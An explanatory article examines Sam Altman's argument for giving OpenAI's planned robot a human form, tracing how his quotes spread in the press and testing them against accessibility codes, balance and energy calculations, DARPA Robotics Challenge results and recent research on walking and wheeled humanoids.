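# Sam Altman's case for the humanoid form in OpenAI's robot plans

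## What Altman said and how the argument runs

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, plans to build a humanoid robot, a machine roughly the size of a person with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. Sam Altman, its chief executive, confirmed the plan in the late summer of 2026 and explained the choice of shape. "The world is very much designed for people," he said, so "matching that form factor seems good". Engineers use "form factor" to mean the overall shape and size of a robot's body.

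Companies that build humanoids have long relied on this reasoning, and others in the field doubt it. Most robots at work today, from welding arms to warehouse carts, look nothing like a person. A human shape might help a robot get through a building, use a handle or a keyboard, or learn by copying people. It might also make the robot more likely to fall over and more expensive than a wheeled machine that does the same work. Altman's one sentence covers all of these separate matters.

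OpenAI has not yet shown the robot in public. According to Gulf Times' *OpenAI confirms plans to build humanoid robot* (2026), a Qatar News Agency report, the company has disclosed neither a final design nor technical specifications. Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*, citing Forbes, adds that OpenAI has announced no prototype, delivery schedule, production target or manufacturing partner. So far, the company has only publicly stated its intention to build the robot, given a reason for it, and advertised jobs.

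### When he said it

On 26 August 2026, TIME magazine published Alex Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, which drew on long interviews with OpenAI's leaders. According to Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*, Heath reported in the article that OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoid robots, and Altman said he believed everyone should eventually have a personal robot.

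The quotations about the robot's shape come from the launch episode of Heath's podcast, Sources, on which Altman was the guest. Sources' *Trailer* set the release for Tuesday 1 September. The Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, *山姆·奥特曼首次明确表态*, 2026) and the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家, *奥尔特曼：OpenAI肯定会研发人形机器人*, 2026) put it a day later. By 5 September, RT en Español's *Todos deberían tener uno* (2026) had reported the remark about a world designed for people in Spanish.

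The remarks drew wider notice in English six weeks later. On 17 October the technology site Engadget published Husain Parvez's *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot* (2026), and a second round of coverage followed within three days, which is why many accounts place the announcement in October. One of them, Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026), also conflated two interviews, crediting the remarks to "Fortune magazine's Sources podcast" with Alyson Shontell as host.

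Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, interviewed Altman separately for her magazine's own series. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) places their meeting on a Friday, which was 11 September. Altman expressed his hope for a "cool demo in 2027" in that interview. The Russian daily Vedomosti reported the demonstration in a headline two days later (*Глава OpenAI анонсировал презентацию человекоподобного робота в 2027 году*, 2026), and Fortune published a transcript on 15 September (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). *Un robot umanoide per OpenAI*, on the Italian site Punto Informatico, quotes his answer at more length. Altman expected to have something impressive to show in 2027, but did not think robots would be walking the streets for a few years after that. In the words quoted there, he does not promise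 that the robot in the demonstration will have legs.

### Which words are his

Sources sells the full episode to subscribers on its site, under the title *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. The episode is also on YouTube, and Punto Informatico places the robot passage at 58:22. The passage then spread through written reports, several of them translations, and its examples changed in the process.

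Altman probably did not name doors, keyboards and tools himself, though the best-known version of his argument attributes them to him. In Gulf Times, the three appear in the reporter's own sentence, after the paraphrase of Altman ends. ITHome published its second article on the subject, *OpenAI将研发人形机器人，奥尔特曼称核心是打造“大脑”* (2026), within an hour of Engadget's. It mentions doors and keyboards between two quotations from Altman, but not in either quotation. The examples most likely come from Engadget's own explanation of what he meant. Punto Informatico's writer explained the same remark using buildings, interfaces and the layout of rooms as examples.

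In ITHome's earlier article, from 3 September, Altman is paraphrased as giving different examples of tools that people designed around their own bodies, such as computers and cars. This is the closest thing to a list of his own, but the paraphrase is in Chinese and has no quotation marks. It may also be inexact, because his "other form factors" becomes "other forms of humanoid robot" in the same article, which changes what he promised.

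The argument looks stronger with some examples than with others. Robots with many kinds of bodies can open a door. A car is a better case for the human form, because the seat, pedals and wheel suit a sitting person with legs, and a robot on a wide wheeled base could not get in. But software can now operate both cars and computers without a robot body. *Sam Altman on humanoid robots* (Loreto, 2025) mentions the self-driving cars already on the streets of San Francisco and Los Angeles, and OpenAI's own models use computers directly.

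### His two qualifications

Altman says OpenAI will build both humanoids and robots of other shapes. When Heath asked whether the company was developing humanoids or machines for data centres, he answered "Both", according to Humanoid.guide. He said "We will definitely do a humanoid", then added "We will do other form factors as well." IT之家 reported in its September article that OpenAI will design non-humanoid robots for particular uses where the human shape has no practical advantage. If that paraphrase is accurate, Altman already accepts the test his critics would apply, which is whether the human shape has a practical advantage for a given use. The remaining question is which uses pass that test.

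He also told Heath that the details of a robot's form are much less important than developing the "brain", meaning the AI system that perceives, plans and controls movement. Reporters have relayed this either as a claim that the brain is more important than the body or, in Parvez's summary for Engadget, as a claim that it is more difficult to create. The two claims often go together, but they have different implications for the choice of shape.

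If the brain matters more than the body, a robot with a good brain and a mediocre body is better than one with a poor brain and a fine body, and its exact shape can be settled later. ITHome's October article gives the example of picking up a mug. The robot has to recognise the mug, find the handle, estimate a grip and apply the right force. None of these steps depends on whether the robot stands on legs or wheels.

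If the brain is also the harder part, engineers should arguably make the body as easy to control as possible. That would count against legs, because a legged robot has to balance. Supporters of the humanoid form reply that balance is itself largely a matter of control, so better AI should make legs easier to use over time. Altman's remarks are consistent with both views.

### The shapes on offer

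The alternatives differ mostly below the waist. A humanoid walks on two legs and depends on dynamic balance, which means it stays upright only by constantly adjusting its movements, as a walking person does. A wheeled humanoid has the same torso and arms on a wheeled base. A wide, heavy base usually gives it static stability, so it stays upright with the power off.

Both are mobile manipulators, a term for any robot that can move around and handle objects, whatever its shape. Other examples are a cart with a single arm and a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. Hybrids, such as robots with wheels at the ends of their legs, are common.

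Makers shape specialised machines for one task or a narrow family of tasks, and many of these machines do not look like robots. ITHome's reporter joked that readers picturing a ChatGPT with knees, bent over the sink, should not rip out their dishwashers yet. The dishwasher is a relevant example because it does a job that people do with two hands, but needs no hands because it changes how the job works.

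An actuator is the motor, gearing and sensors that move one joint. A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint or body can move, so an elbow that only bends has one and a shoulder has three. The end effector is the part at the end of the arm that touches objects, such as a five-fingered hand, a gripper with two jaws or a suction cup.

"Human shape" is therefore a set of separate design choices. A robot can have human reach and arm length but a gripper instead of a hand and wheels instead of feet. Evidence that one human feature is useful does not show that the others are, and much of the public argument about humanoids goes wrong by treating success with hands as evidence for legs.

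### The argument in four steps

Altman's two clauses leave out most of the reasoning. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. People have fitted their spaces and tools to human bodies.
2. A robot with a human shape can use those spaces and tools unchanged.
3. One such robot can do many different jobs.
4. Building that robot beats the alternatives, which are to alter the spaces or to build several different machines.

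In the published quotations, Altman states the premise about the world and a mild form of the conclusion. Reporters supplied much of the reasoning that connects them. Gulf Times wrote that humanoids could "potentially" work "without extensive modifications" to their surroundings. Ubergizmo made the stronger claim that a robot could operate in "virtually any environment", which would reduce manufacturing and running costs. Altman does not claim these savings in the published quotations.

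The premise that people build for people is broadly true but a little too simple. They also build for wheelchairs, prams, delivery trolleys and forklifts, and much modern floor space would be useless to its owners if nothing on wheels could cross it. Altman's phrase "very much" allows for this.

If a kitchen suits human bodies, a person can work in it, but it does not follow that only a person-shaped thing can, or that every person-shaped thing can. For example, to open a door with a lever handle, something has to press the lever down and then push or pull the door round on its hinges. If the door resists with a turning force *T*, and the handle is at a distance *d* from the hinges, the force needed at the handle is *F* = *T* / *d* (for a push at right angles to the door). The job therefore requires a force of size *F* at the height of the handle, from a body narrow enough to follow through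 the gap, but it does not require legs. A person can supply the force, and so can an arm on a cart. A small motor fixed to the door frame can also do it, with no robot present. Adding the motor is a retrofit, a change to an existing building or workplace so that a robot can work in it.

A robot may also have two arms and ten fingers in the right places and still drop the mug, because the mug's designer assumed a hand with skin, a sense of touch and decades of practice. A human shape doesn't provide these, so engineers have to add them separately, and much of that work goes into the "brain".

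Whether one robot can do many jobs also depends mostly on software. In WIRED's *Move Aside, Chatbots*, the magazine's writer Will Knight explained the industry's interest in humanoids by their potential to climb stairs, sit in vehicles and do anything else a person could. The body makes these things possible, but what a robot can actually do depends on the tasks it has learned and how reliably it performs them. Mossalgue sensibly proposes measuring which jobs the robot completes, how often a person has to step in, and how much useful work it does between interruptions. A humanoid that does one job well and nine others badly by these measures is, for its owner, a specialised machine.

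The last step is a comparison of costs, and it can be put in symbols. Take a fixed amount of work made up of *n* different jobs. Let *H* be the full cost of having humanoids do all of it, including upkeep and supervision. Let *M*₁ to *M*ₙ be the costs of a specialised machine for each job, and *R* the cost of any retrofits those machines need. The humanoid wins if

*H* < *M*₁ + *M*₂ + … + *M*ₙ + *R*

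The right-hand side grows quickly when many small jobs are scattered through a building, which gives the humanoid a chance. It has very little chance when one job is repeated all day, because there is only one *M* and the specialised machine is usually faster. Fortune (2025), covering a humanoid summit in Silicon Valley, contrasted humanoids with machines whose speed and precision are hard for both today's humanoids and people to match.

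The usual comparison sets one general robot against many single-purpose ones and leaves out general robots with a different shape. If *G* is the cost of doing the same work with wheeled humanoids and *R*′ is the cost of the ramps or door motors they need, the legged humanoid must also satisfy *H* < *G* + *R*′. This condition is much harder to meet, because the wheeled robot has the same arms, can run much the same software and can also switch between jobs. The legged robot is therefore no longer favored for its generality, only for whatever legs can do that wheels cannot.

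An investor named Rockley told Fortune (2024) that she was staying with non-humanoid robots because humanoids would need "decades upon decades" to take off commercially. Sales have since grown faster than that suggests. John Koetsier, who covered OpenAI's plan for Forbes, writes in his own summary, *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot*, that global humanoid shipments rose 272% in the first half of 2026. But shipments can include robots delivered to research laboratories and showrooms, so the figure doesn't show whether the machines do enough work to pay for themselves.

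### How much "seems good" claims

Altman's phrase, "seems good", is modest. It requires only that the human shape be a sensible default for a robot whose jobs nobody can list in advance. A one-armed cart that could open a door and take the lift to another floor would disprove the stronger claim that a robot must be humanoid to work among people, but it would not disprove Altman's. His position is reasonable for a company that wants to sell general-purpose robots and does not yet know who will buy them or for what.

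Altman's phrase "seems good" is so modest that it settles very little about a robot's design. It gives OpenAI no reason to prefer legs to wheels, or five fingers to a two-jawed gripper. It would still be true if nearly all the benefit came from having arms at the right height. To choose a design, someone has to measure the benefits and drawbacks of each part of the human shape.

Earlier arguments for humanoids had the same limits. Honda gave much the same reason for ASIMO, the walking robot it presented in 2000. It made the robot 120 centimetres tall, the size of a child, so that it could reach light switches and door handles and work at tables. Those requirements determine the robot's reach but leave much of the rest of the design open. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has argued that humanoids are the easiest robots to fit into the world because people built it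 for themselves. Brett Adcock, the founder of the robot company Figure, has presented the choice as one between a single general humanoid and a vast number of single-task robots, which leaves out a general robot on wheels.

### OpenAI's way back to robots

OpenAI has worked on robotics on and off for most of its history. In June 2016, half a year after its founding, it announced a robot project that Fortune (2016) described as an "off-the-shelf" machine for others to manufacture. OpenAI's best-known robotics result was Dactyl, a robotic hand that learned in simulation to handle real objects and solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019. Dactyl was only a hand, with no body attached, but it showed that software could control a hard-to-control hand years before anyone at OpenAI talked about building legs.

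The company then closed the team. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* dates the closure to October 2020, while other accounts give 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led the work, said OpenAI needed to focus on language models and training with human feedback. The robotics group could not get the huge datasets that this kind of research depended on. A company with its own fleet of robots could try to fix that shortage.

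For some years OpenAI was involved in robotics through other companies. It invested in 1X and Figure, which both make humanoids, and in Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose AI for robots. It joined Figure's $675 million funding round in 2024 and supplied AI for robots that Figure was testing in BMW factories. Figure ended the collaboration in February 2025 and took the AI work in-house. Adcock said at the time that hardware and software had to be developed together in AI for physical machines.

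The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that OpenAI had by then discussed building its own humanoid, a story retold in *OpenAI 'considered' building a humanoid robot*. Around the same period, the company advertised three hardware jobs, for a sensor engineer, a mechanical engineer for gearboxes and motors, and a technical project manager. One listing mentioned exploring "a broad range of robotic form factors". In May 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that humanoid robots were coming and would "feel very sci-fi", but he was talking about the industry, not a product.

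The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports that the present team grew out of research on world simulation under Aditya Ramesh. That programme had also absorbed the staff of Sora, the video app that OpenAI shut down. At the end of May 2026, Altman posted on X that the robotics group was hiring. Ticong (2026), in *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*, writes that he wanted robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure in the near term, and a personal robot for everyone later. Ticong found this target "more grounded than the humanoid race around it". The commitment to a humanoid became explicit three months later.

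OpenAI's job listings show that it takes the robot's hardware seriously, even though Altman calls it the less important half. In early September Forbes counted 19 open robotics positions in San Francisco, including four on actuators, along with a programme manager for actuator work. By 18 October ITHome counted 27 robotics openings. One actuator engineer would be responsible for motors, transmissions, sensing and heat, with an emphasis on torque density (turning force for a given weight) and on designs that a factory can produce in volume. Humanoid.guide points out that a company that wanted to put its model into somebody else's robot would not need any of this. Actuators make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to a McKinsey estimate that Forbes cited.

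The job advertisements are good evidence that OpenAI intends to build robot bodies, but weaker evidence about what form they will take. Strong, light actuators matter a great deal in a leg that carries the whole robot, but the arms of a wheeled humanoid need them too. Another OpenAI listing, for robotics operations, describes work across several robot forms.

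## Moving through buildings on legs or wheels

How often a robot needs legs rather than wheels depends on the building. In the United States, the law requires many building owners to provide a route for people in wheelchairs, so robots need legs less often in those buildings.

### What a building demands of a robot

To get around a building, a robot has to fit through doors and aisles, cross thresholds, change floors, avoid objects people have left in the way, and reach handles and buttons. The U.S. Access Board's *Americans with Disabilities Act Accessibility Standards* set numerical requirements for most of these features. The Department of Justice's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design* (2010) require new and altered government buildings, commercial facilities and public accommodations such as shops and hotels to meet them.

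| Feature | Requirement on an accessible route |
|---|---|
| Door opening | At least 32 in (815 mm) clear, with the door open 90 degrees |
| Corridor or aisle | At least 36 in (915 mm) wide, or 32 in for short stretches |
| Threshold | At most ½ in (13 mm) high |
| Ramp | No steeper than 1:12, rising at most 30 in (760 mm) between landings |
| Door handle | 34 to 48 in (865 to 1220 mm) above the floor |
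| Force to open an interior hinged door | At most 5 lb (22.2 N), except for fire doors |
| Room to pull a door open from the front | 60 in (1525 mm) deep, plus 18 in (455 mm) beside the latch |

A fairly large robot can work within these limits. Momaro, which the University of Bonn built for disaster work, has two adult-sized arms on a base with four legs, each ending in a pair of wheels. *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018) gives its footprint as 80 by 70 centimetres. Its narrower side fits through a standard doorway with almost 6 centimetres to spare on each side. That is tight, but Momaro can drive sideways to correct its position.

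Thresholds are easy and stairs are not, for a reason that comes down to the size of the wheel. Suppose a robot pushes a wheel of radius *r*, carrying a load *W*, against a step of height *h*. The horizontal push needed at the axle is

*F* = *W* √(2*rh* − *h*²) / (*r* − *h*)

For a wheel with a 9-centimetre radius and a 13-millimetre threshold, *F* is about 0.6 *W*. As *h* approaches *r* the push grows without limit, so no amount of pushing takes that wheel up a 17-centimetre stair. (A driven wheel with good grip does somewhat better, but not twice its own radius better.)

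Ramps solve this only for small changes of level. A 1:12 ramp has a gentle slope of less than 5 degrees, but it takes up 12 metres of floor for every metre of height. Between storeys, buildings rely on lifts, which the standards count as part of an accessible route. A wheeled robot can therefore reach the upper floors if it can press the button or signal the lift electronically.

In buildings that meet accessibility standards, a robot on wheels can usually get from the entrance to the areas the public uses. The standards cover the building but not loose objects, such as boxes left in a corridor, which could block the robot.

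### Where the rules stop

Altman wants everyone to have a personal robot eventually, but these rules don't apply to most homes. According to the Access Board's *Guide to the ADA*, the law doesn't cover private residential housing, although state or local codes may. A house with three 17-centimetre steps at the front door would need a ramp about 6 metres long at the legal slope. If the bedrooms are upstairs and there is no lift, a wheeled robot can work on only one floor, and the owner would need a second robot for the other.

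The accessibility rules also have gaps in workplaces. The U.S. Access Board applies them to additions and altered parts of existing buildings, so an old, unaltered building may have narrow doors and steps. An official advisory reproduced by Corada says that areas only employees use need not be fully accessible. Equipment may narrow the paths through these areas. The standards also exempt scaffolding and other structures used in construction, and raised places such as fire towers. The text on Corada also exempts machinery spaces and places people can reach only by ladders, catwalks, crawl spaces or very narrow passages.

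Wheels are useless on a ladder, but a human body isn't necessarily the best one for climbing it. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that the robots that climbed best in a 2013 disaster-robot contest could walk with their knees pointing backwards, while the more human-like Atlas struggled. Climbing ladders remains a research problem for humanoids, and *LadderMan* (2026) is a recent attempt to solve it.

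### How robots stay upright

A robot is statically stable if its centre of mass is directly above its support polygon, the area inside a rubber band stretched round all its points of contact with the floor. It falls only if something tilts it until its centre of mass passes the edge of that area. If the centre of mass is at height *h* and a horizontal distance *d* from the edge, the tipping angle *θ* is given by tan *θ* = *d*/*h*. If *h* is 70 centimetres, a robot whose base extends 35 centimetres each way, as Momaro's does across its narrower side, tips at about 27 degrees, while one whose feet extend 10 centimetres in front of its centre of mass tips forward at about 8 degrees.

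Walking gives up even this margin for much of each step. The robot lifts one foot, and the support polygon shrinks to the other. The body begins to fall, the controller swings the free foot towards the place where the body is heading, and the foot lands in time to catch it. The simplest model treats the robot as a single mass on a weightless leg, with horizontal acceleration

*a* = (*g*/*h*)(*x* − *p*)

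Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *x* is the position of the centre of mass, and *p* is the centre of pressure, the point where the floor's push on the foot effectively acts. The further the body leans from *p*, the faster it accelerates away. With *h* at 70 centimetres, a lean of 1 centimetre grows to about 21 centimetres in one second if the robot does not correct it.

The ankles can shift *p*, but only within the foot. Engineers therefore calculate a "capture point", the place where the robot must put its centre of pressure to come to rest:

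*c* = *x* + *v* √(*h*/*g*)

At a speed *v* of half a metre per second, *c* is about 13 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. The robot can stop without stepping if its foot already covers that spot; otherwise it has to take a step or fall.

Atkeson's team used a version of this quantity that also accounts for outside forces. When the padding around their robot's head caught on a door frame, the software detected a sideways force and delayed lifting a foot. The team credits the method with preventing several falls, mostly because it stopped the robot early enough for a person to step in. Tracking only the position of the centre of mass usually gave a warning too late, because position leaves out speed.

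Opening a door disturbs a robot's balance even on a flat floor. A horizontal push *F* at height *H* moves the centre of pressure by *FH*/*W*, where *W* is the robot's weight. At the legal limit of 22.2 newtons, and with the handle 1 metre up, a 30-kilogram robot's centre of pressure moves by about 7 centimetres, which uses up most of a 10-centimetre margin. A humanoid can compensate by leaning into the door, as people do, but it has to get the lean right each time. Momaro, which weighs 58 kilograms, barely needs to compensate because its centre of pressure moves by only 4 centimetres out of a 35-centimetre margin.

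Wheels don't guarantee static stability, however. A robot on two side-by-side wheels has to balance all the time, and a tall robot on four can tip if it brakes hard or reaches too far with a load. A wide base and a low centre of mass give static stability, but they take up floor space.

### What it costs to walk

Cost of transport allows a comparison of the energy that different machines use to move:

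CoT = *P* / (*mgv*) = *E* / (*mgd*)

*P* is power, *m* is mass, *v* is speed, *E* is energy and *d* is distance. The result has no units. A value of 1 means moving the robot one metre along the floor takes as much energy as lifting it one metre.

Legged robots can walk efficiently. Ranger, an experimental walker, reached a cost of transport of 0.19, lower than that of a walking person, according to *Zippy* (2025). But its designers built it to walk efficiently, not to carry things or open doors. The Unitree G1, a 33-kilogram robot that many laboratories use, is a better guide to a working humanoid. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) measured its cost of transport at about 0.45 at 1 metre per second in simulation. The figure fell to about 0.41 when they tilted gravity early in training, so that the robot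 learned to step as if it were walking downhill. On the real robot, the method cut the cost of transport by 16% when combined with human motion data. Without that data the reduction was 4.5%, which is within the variation between trials.

These figures count only mechanical work at the joints, not the battery energy used by the computers and electronics or lost as heat in the motors. In *X2-N*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both mechanical work and total energy use on the same robot, walking and rolling. X2-N is a 30.7-kilogram humanoid, 1.3 metres tall, whose feet are wheels lying on their sides. It can twist its ankles to stand the wheels upright and drive. The team sent it back and forth along an 8-metre indoor path, 160 metres in total.

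| Movement | Commanded speed (m/s) | Actual speed, roughly (m/s) | CoT, joints only | CoT, from the battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.72 |
| Walking | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Walking | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.65 |
| Rolling, knees straight | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Rolling, knees straight | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Rolling, knees straight | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

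At a commanded 1 metre per second, walking appears to use five times as much energy as rolling. But dividing the reported energy for 16 metres by the reported power gives the travel time, which shows that the walking robot moved at only about a third of the commanded speed, so its computers ran for much longer on the way. At similar actual speeds, around 0.4 to 0.45 metres per second, walking uses about one and a half times as much energy as rolling. When the best result for each is compared, walking uses about three times as much.

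X2-N used 74 watts just standing still, nearly all of it for things other than moving its joints. Over a working day, this baseline matters more than the difference between legs and wheels. Suppose the robot works for eight hours, covers 4 kilometres in total and stands on its feet for the rest of the time. (The energy that its arms use is left out, since it would be the same either way.)

- Walking takes 2.7 hours and 342 watt-hours. Standing for the other 5.3 hours takes 394, for a total of 736.
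- Rolling takes 1 hour and 110 watt-hours. Standing for the other 7 hours takes 519, for a total of 629.

Walking adds about 17% to the energy the robot needs for the shift. The lost time is a bigger problem, because the walking robot has 1.7 fewer hours to work. At 10 kilometres a day, walking would take 6.7 of the eight hours and use 39% more energy than rolling. X2-N walks slowly, and a faster robot would lose less time. Still, the example suggests that battery life is a weak argument against legs in a home or a small workshop and a much stronger one in a large warehouse.

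Tests on four-legged robots also found that rolling takes less energy than walking. In *WaveForward* (2026), a robot on unpowered castors used 41 watt-hours over a route that took 91 on plain feet. Its cost of transport, calculated from joint work, fell by 89%, but the energy it consumed fell by only 55%. *Keep Rollin'* (2018) reports a mechanical cost of transport of 0.1 for the quadruped ANYmal driving on wheels at 2 metres per second, 83% less than walking. That percentage is accurate, but it covers only part of the energy the battery has to supply.

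### A contest built on the same premise

In June 2015, 23 teams competed in the finals of the Robotics Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in Pomona, California. The Fukushima nuclear accident had prompted DARPA to look for robots that could work in places built for people when people could not go in. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017) lists eight tasks: drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Operators guided the robots remotely, over a connection that DARPA deliberately made unreliable. Each run had a one-hour limit, and the faster time broke ties.

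| Team | Robot | How it moved | Tasks | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | DRC-HUBO | Two legs, with wheels at the knees | 8 | 44:28 |
| IHMC | Atlas | Two legs | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue | CHIMP | Tracks on its arms and legs | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo Rescue | Momaro | Four legs ending in wheels | 7 | 34:00 |
| RoboSimian | RoboSimian | Four limbs, plus wheels | 7 | 47:59 |
| MIT | Atlas | Two legs | 7 | 50:25 |
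| WPI-CMU | Atlas | Two legs | 7 | 56:06 |

Most teams brought robots that could only walk on two legs, but four of the top five robots also had wheels or tracks, as Schwarz and colleagues point out.

The winner, DRC-HUBO, was a humanoid that avoided walking where it could. Jun Ho Oh, who led the KAIST team, told IEEE Spectrum that a human form had advantages in human surroundings, but said of two-legged walking, "One single thing goes wrong, the result is catastrophic." He put wheels on the robot's knees. It opened the door and turned the valve while kneeling, then drove through the rubble feet first, like a bulldozer. It stood to reach a plug higher than the door knob, and again to climb the stairs. It climbed them backwards, with its torso turned 180 degrees so its cameras could see its feet.

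The winning run is good evidence for a body that can stand and climb when it has to. It is weaker evidence for walking between jobs, or for copying human joints, since no person can turn their waist as far as the winning robot did. The height of the plug isn't much of an argument for legs, because a wheeled robot can raise its arms on a lifting column. The stairs are a better argument, since Momaro and RoboSimian did not attempt them, although CHIMP drove up them on its tracks.

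Momaro, which has four wheeled legs, also completed the driving task, although driving should have favoured human-shaped robots more clearly than any other task. The vehicle was an open utility model that teams could modify, and KAIST fitted a pair of levers so that its robot could work the accelerator. An ordinary car with doors and a roof would be a harder test for a body like Momaro's.

The falls became the best-known part of the event. Popular Science's *Twilight of the Bipeds* describes a 400-pound Atlas that fell twice in its first run while trying to shuffle around barriers. Atkeson and colleagues report that most of the humanoids fell and that no biped got up again. According to IEEE Spectrum, CHIMP did get up by itself, but people had to use a gantry to lift the other robots that fell that day.

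The risk of falling also limited how much teams practised. CHIMP's team leader told Popular Science that most of the Atlas teams scored nothing in the rehearsal because they did not want to risk their robots. His own team attempted all eight tasks. KAIST practised for over a month without safety cables, and its robot completed every task both walking and kneeling.

Wheels and tracks did not always prevent falls, though. CHIMP and another wheeled machine fell, and DRC-HUBO and Momaro nearly did. The WPI-CMU Atlas, a pure biped, did not fall on either day. Atkeson, a member of that team, and his co-authors found no falls caused by fast movement. They blame operator mistakes, software bugs and faulty perception, including a 4-centimetre error in one robot's estimate of the ground's height. The top six teams all made serious operator errors.

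The course favored robots that could drive most of the way, since it had flat floors, light debris and one short staircase, but many real buildings favor them too. Robots could choose between crossing loose debris and a field of tilted blocks. The wheeled robots chose the debris, and every biped that got that far chose the blocks. The result is strong evidence against two-legged walking as engineers could control it in 2015, but weaker evidence against legs in general.

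### What walking robots do now

Progress was slow at first. In 2019, *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* reported 33 timed runs of a bomb-disposal exercise. Nineteen succeeded and ten ended in falls. Four of the falls happened when the robot caught its toe on a cinder block.

Control has since improved a great deal, largely because robots now learn to walk by trial and error in simulation and use cameras to see where to put their feet. In *STEP* (November 2026), a humanoid completed 98 of 100 trials on real obstacles without help, and both failures were at a 70-centimetre gap. It succeeded in all 20 attempts on each of three obstacles: 20-centimetre stairs, a 40-centimetre platform and randomly placed stepping stones. It also went up and down 15-centimetre stairs backwards 20 times, with its camera facing away from the direction of travel.

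Other robots have climbed staircases that were not built for experiments. A humanoid in *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) went up and down six of them, each with different dimensions. In *FastStair* (2026), a full-size humanoid climbed 33 steps at the Canton Tower in Guangzhou within 12 seconds, sometimes taking two at a time. A wheeled robot would need 67 metres of ramp, plus landings, to rise the same 5.6 metres at the legal slope.

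Foot placement can still determine whether a robot falls. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) tested a controller trained to avoid stepping on edges. The robot succeeded in all ten attempts going up and all ten going down. Without that part of the training, it succeeded in eight of ten going up and six of ten going down.

Longer routes are harder. *RPL* (2026) sent a Unitree G1 back and forth along a 50-metre course with a slope, stairs and stepping stones, and counted a single misstep as failure. Six of ten runs succeeded, three with a 2-kilogram load and three without. This is consistent with 98 successes out of 100 on separate obstacles, because a robot with a 98% chance of passing each obstacle would get past 25 in a row only about 60% of the time.

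A working robot would need to be far more reliable. If it climbs 20 flights of stairs a day for 250 days a year, it climbs 5,000 flights, and it has to succeed on 99.98% of them to fall no more than once. Twenty successes out of 20 cannot establish a rate close to that, since a robot that failed on one flight in eight would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. These trials show that humanoids can climb ordinary stairs, but how often they fall over months of work is still unknown, and it matters a great deal when there are people on the stairs below.

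### The best case for legs

The clearest advantage of legs is on stairs, but they also help a robot get close to its work. A standing biped takes up little floor space. X2-N measures 47 by 23 centimetres from above, about a fifth of the area of Momaro's base, although it is also a smaller and lighter robot. A narrow body can turn around in an aisle where a wide base would have to reverse out, and it can go sideways through a gap, as Atkeson's Atlas did at the contest door.

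The smaller a wheeled robot's footprint, the more easily it tips over. To stay upright while its arms reach out, it needs either a wide base or a lot of weight near the floor. A legged robot can put one foot forward, lean back against a load or bend its knees. If a dishwasher door is open, a wheeled robot with a wide base has to stop in front of it, while a legged robot can stand to one side with a foot beyond the door and reach over.

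Ning and colleagues found that when the X2-N robot stood still, it resisted pushes and heavy loads better on flat feet than on its two wheels. When it moved, the wheels kept its body and hands steadier, because each footstep shook the robot. X2-N has to balance on its two wheels, so the comparison doesn't apply to a robot on a broad four-wheeled base.

People also steady themselves by holding the banister, leaning on a counter or putting a hand on the wall, and robots have been slow to do the same. None of the robots in the 2015 finals used the stair railings, which Atkeson and colleagues called "startling". They explain that more contact makes a task mechanically easier but harder to plan. A humanoid that could brace itself this way would make better use of its shape, and better software might be enough to make that possible.

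Legs matter most in homes and in older or cramped workplaces. In a building that meets accessibility standards, a narrow wheeled humanoid with a lifting torso can do much of the same work, and legs have an advantage only when people leave obstacles on the floor or the lift is out of order.

### Putting wheels on the legs

A robot can combine wheels and legs, driving on flat ground and stepping when it meets an obstacle. *A Reconfigured Wheel-Legged Robot for Enhanced Steering and Adaptability* (2025) describes one that handles steps of up to 15 centimetres. It drives until it detects a stumble on a stair, switches to walking, and returns to driving at the top. The robot in *ATRos* (2025) rolled down a flight of 13-centimetre outdoor stairs and climbed back up using both wheels and legs. The steps at the Canton Tower were 17 centimetres high, so ordinary walking humanoids still have an advantage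 on stairs.

Combining legs and wheels saves time even without stairs. In a later DARPA contest, held underground, the wheeled version of ANYmal averaged half a metre per second, more than double the speed of the version without wheels. According to *Rolling in the Deep* (2019), driving and stepping at the same time used twice as much energy as driving alone but 42% less than walking.

Most wheel-legged robots have no arms, and they stand on small points of contact, which makes it hard to work with steady hands. X2-N is designed to add wheels while keeping the rest of the humanoid form. The motor that drives each wheel also turns the leg when the wheel lies flat, so changing shape needs no extra motors. The drawback is that each leg can reach only 81 to 88% of the space a conventional leg can, depending on how it is measured. Each change takes around two seconds, and going from feet to wheels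 and back uses about 750 joules. In the eight-hour example above, doing this a hundred times would add only 21 watt-hours.

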